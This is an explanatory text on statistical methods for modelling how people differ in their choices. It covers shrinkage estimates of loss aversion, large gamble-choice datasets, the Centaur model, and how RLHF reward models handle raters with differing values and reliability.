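- One flexible model, such as a neural network, trained on everyone's choices. It needs no λ. If its input includes a person's earlier choices, it can learn to predict caution from someone who has been cautious so far.

A formula with personal parameters lets people differ in their parameter values but not in the rule they follow. If a man refuses every bet that could lose him money, whatever the prize, the analyst can still calculate a loss-aversion parameter (λ) for him, but it will describe his choices badly. A flexible model could learn his rule, but only if enough people in the training data follow it.

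### How a hierarchical model borrows from the group

A hierarchical model estimates how much people differ at the same time as it estimates each person's parameters. A simple version, called empirical Bayes shrinkage, works like this for λ:

1. Estimate each person's λ from that person's choices alone, along with *V*, the variance of the error in the estimate.
2. Average the estimates to get a group mean, giving more weight to the precise ones.
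3. Subtract the average *V* from the variance of the estimates. The remainder, τ², measures how much people's true values vary.
4. Move each person's estimate towards the group mean. The new estimate is ω × (own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (group mean), where ω = τ²/(τ² + *V*).

Suppose the group mean of λ is 2 and people's true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so τ² is 0.25. One woman's few choices give an estimate of 3.5, with a standard error of 1. Then ω is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and her new estimate is 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.3. If she made sixteen times as many choices and they still gave 3.5, ω would rise to 0.8 and her new estimate to 3.2. The earlier correction of one person's high score on a bias test used the same formula, with the test's reliability as ω.

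Pulling her estimate down makes sense if most people whose choices suggest 3.5 are ordinary people who happened to refuse a few bets. But if she really is that cautious, the lower estimate is wrong, and this kind of error mainly affects people who differ from the majority.

For example, suppose λ averages 1.8 among 90% of people and 3.8 among the other 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The overall mean is then 2.0 and τ² is 0.45. If each person's own estimate has a standard error of 1, ω is about 0.31. Shrinkage reduces the typical error for the majority from 1 to 0.4, but increases it for the minority from 1 to 1.3, because an average member of the minority is estimated at about 2.6 instead of 3.8. The average error over the whole population still falls a lot, which hides the increase for the minority.

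Giving each group a separate mean solves this problem if the analyst has recorded the groups that matter. Separate means for each country would not help a religious minority spread across all of them. The formula also moves estimates furthest toward the mean for people who have answered few questions, so it is least accurate for unusual groups with little data.

### A million choices between gambles

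Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) built Choices13k, an unusually large data set of risky choices. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports that 14,711 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between gambles for real bonuses. The data set covers 13,006 pairs of gambles. Each worker saw 20 pairs and chose five times from each, which produced more than a million choices.

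Peterson and colleagues fitted neural networks to these choices, including a neural version of prospect theory. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that this neural version predicted which gamble people preferred with 82.33% accuracy. The same paper reports an automatic search for short formulas that fit the data. The search found a version of prospect theory that did as well, with 82.4% accuracy, using one set of parameters for everyone.

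No model could have scored 100%. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), an early description of the data, reports that an average of 16 people answered each problem. If 55% of the population prefer one gamble and each person always makes the same choice, most people in a sample of 16 will choose the other gamble about a quarter of the time.

These models predict the share of people who choose each gamble, which can hide differences between individuals. If the share is 50%, half the workers may always choose A and the other half always B, or every worker may switch back and forth. In the first case, the two halves have clear and opposite preferences. A model fitted only to the overall share can't distinguish the two cases, although each worker's repeated choices could.

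The tests also used new gambles but not new populations. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* describes a network trained on 8,831 pairs of gambles and tested on 1,000 others that the same pool of workers had answered. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, describes the workers as based in the United States and lists no variables for grouping them. So the data can't show whether one formula suits both younger and older Americans, let alone people in Ethiopia or Nicaragua, whose probability weights differed greatly from Americans' in l'Haridon and Vieider's experiments.

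### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took the flexible approach much further in *Centaur*. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, into text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice, and called the resulting model Centaur.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% (calculated from the average log-likelihood) to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

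This comparison favours Centaur, however. The psychologists' models had one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur's input included everything a participant had done so far, so its predictions could adapt to that person. A hierarchical model that updated each person's parameters after every choice would have been a fairer comparison.

Another of their analyses suggests that this matters. In one experiment, participants chose between products that several experts had rated. Binz and colleagues improved an existing formula by studying choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. The new formula matched Centaur when they fitted it separately to each participant (it scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better).

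Centaur can also represent more than one strategy, so fitting a single model doesn't require assuming that everyone behaves like the average participant. In one learning task, some people repeat choices that were just rewarded, others plan ahead using what they know about the task, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on this task many times, the runs included all three patterns.

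Centaur continued to predict well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or used a task with three options instead of two. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than plain Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. These tests used new tasks, and none was designed to test the model on a country or culture left out of the training data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data include some cross-cultural studies but are still strongly biased towards WEIRD participants. They also say the data lack the information about age, personality and social background that a model would need to capture individual differences.

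Critics have mostly objected to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behaviour, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can match people's answers without thinking as they do. Centaur's predictions also don't separate what people want from how they reason. A program can predict choices well without inferring the right values, as in Shah and colleagues' simulations.

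### Who rates the chatbots

Chatbot developers also fit one model to many people. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a program called a reward model to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer. In the standard method, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it, each rater has separate values and chooses with some random error, but the developer fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

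To study the differences, researchers need data on who each rater is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and values, then talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones. For each opening prompt, they saw answers from up to four of 21 language models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

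Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed widely over whether it should reflect their own values. Model rankings also varied by region, with one model seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall and another seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very noisy. When the researchers let only one group, such as men, choose a model, people outside that group tended to be less satisfied with it.

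In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But the figure doesn't directly measure how much people's values differ. Any model sometimes writes a poor answer, so two people with identical tastes who asked different questions could easily prefer different models.

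Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) controlled the answers more closely in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between prepared answers, which ranged from traditional to secular and from stressing security to stressing self-expression. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

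Some of that spread is noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two contrasts, so each person answered around seven prompts on each contrast if the prompts were evenly divided. The researchers scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on which side it favoured. If everyone had chosen at random among these three options, people's average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Checking how well people's choices on half the prompts predicted their choices on the other half would show how much of the variation is real.

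Zhang and colleagues also found that language models produce too narrow a range of answers for raters to choose from. They tested 21 models, and in 60% to 80% of cases a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional answer, or none that stressed security. A grieving person who would like a chatbot to mention her faith can't show this by choosing among four secular replies, so no analysis of her choices can reveal it.

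Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. Many of its prompts have answers from at least ten people, which makes it easier to separate disagreement between people from differences between questions.

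### Adjusting for how each person uses the scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to 1,394 of the PRISM participants. He started from one reward model for everyone and converted its scores into each person's ratings with the formula

rating = *a* × score + *b*.

A generous rater has a high *b*, and someone whose ratings rise steeply from bad answers to good ones has a high *a*. Raj estimated both numbers for each person and moved the estimates towards the average, as in the example with λ. He then tested the predictions on ratings he had held back.

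| Method | Typical error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted scores | 27.1 |
| Same *a* and *b* for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate *a* and *b* for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate *a* and *b*, moved towards the average | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using the same numbers for everyone. Most of this reduction came from learning how generous each person was, since adjusting *b* alone reduced the error by 7.5%. When Raj tested the method on whole conversations he had left out, the improvement fell to 5.9%. On the same test, another method that sorts people into learned types improved predictions by 8.1%.

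Raj reports that shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%, so the average gain again includes some losses. Shrinkage beat the pooled version only with at least five ratings per person, and it did worse with about three. He warns that it may misrepresent members of minorities who have given few ratings.

The adjustment didn't change the model's predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer. Stretching or shifting the scores leaves their order unchanged as long as *a* is positive, so accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.3% with or without the adjustment. The method therefore can't represent someone who likes the answers that most people dislike. It also doesn't separate values from reasoning, because a high *a* could mean that a person cares a lot about the difference between two answers or that they like to use the ends of the slider.

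A rater's background was a poor guide to their *a* and *b*. Raj compared both with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and *b* remained, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Other methods estimate how closely each rater's choices follow a shared set of scores. They replace the single consistency parameter β with one for each person or type of person.

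In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let a rater's consistency, which they call rationality, depend on the rater's background. They fitted their model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Because choices reveal only the product of consistency and value, they had to fix part of the consistency formula in advance. They estimated higher consistency for people aged 35 to 64 than for the baseline group, and for people somewhat familiar with chatbots. Fluency in English made very little difference.

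"Rationality" is a misleading name for what this method measures, because the model assumes everyone has the same values and so treats any disagreement about values as a difference in reasoning. Suppose most older raters prefer cautious answers, while younger raters are evenly divided. The shared scores will be higher for cautious answers, so younger raters will seem less rational only because half of them want something else.

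Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat every comparison as independent even though each person supplied about 28. Their finding that background matters is still compatible with Raj's result, because in a large data set a small difference between age groups can be statistically significant even when knowing a person's age hardly helps to predict their choices.

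*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a rater's consistency be negative. If a rater's choices regularly contradict the shared scores, the program reverses them and counts them as support for the majority's view. In simulated robot-control tasks, the program worked well when some raters deliberately gave wrong answers, while a standard program that treated all raters equally failed.

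The method would be harmful if those raters wanted something different. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the program could count each minority choice of B as further evidence for A. The choices can't show which side is right, because reversing both the scores and everyone's reliability leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most raters are reliable, which is reasonable for a robot task with a known goal but not for a question about religion.

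Individual reliability is hard to estimate even when questions have correct answers. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one expertise score for each annotator without seeing the correct answers. On four data sets with several options per question, its estimates for annotators with a true score of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. On a data set with only two options, the estimate fell to 0.28. This is a serious limitation because raters who train chatbots usually choose between two answers.

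A person's reliability may also vary from one question to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for setting a rater's consistency by the overall situation rather than by the answers being compared. Someone might judge two recipes carefully but choose the longer of two legal explanations because it looks more thorough. A single β for that person would be wrong in both cases.

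### Telling disagreement from error

Developers can instead give each person or group a separate set of values and assume that everyone chooses in the same way. The model can then represent a minority that wants something different, but it also counts every systematic mistake as a preference. If raters in one country choose longer answers because they mistake length for quality, developers will infer that those raters like long answers.

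Learning separate values also takes more informative data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal the mix of hidden types in a population, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, suppose half of a population rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person compares only one pair, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens in a population where half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because the middle answer is always B in the first and always A in the second.

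Asking people the same question twice would help distinguish steady disagreement from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses raters' inconsistency as a warning that their recorded answers may not be real preferences. Suppose most people prefer A, but one woman chooses B 88% of the time and another chooses B 50% of the time. The first will give the same answer twice about 79% of the time, and the second 50% of the time. A program that measured reliability by agreement with the majority would rate the first woman as worse than random, although she is much more consistent than the second. Her steady choice of B could still be a mistake, which repeating the question would not reveal.
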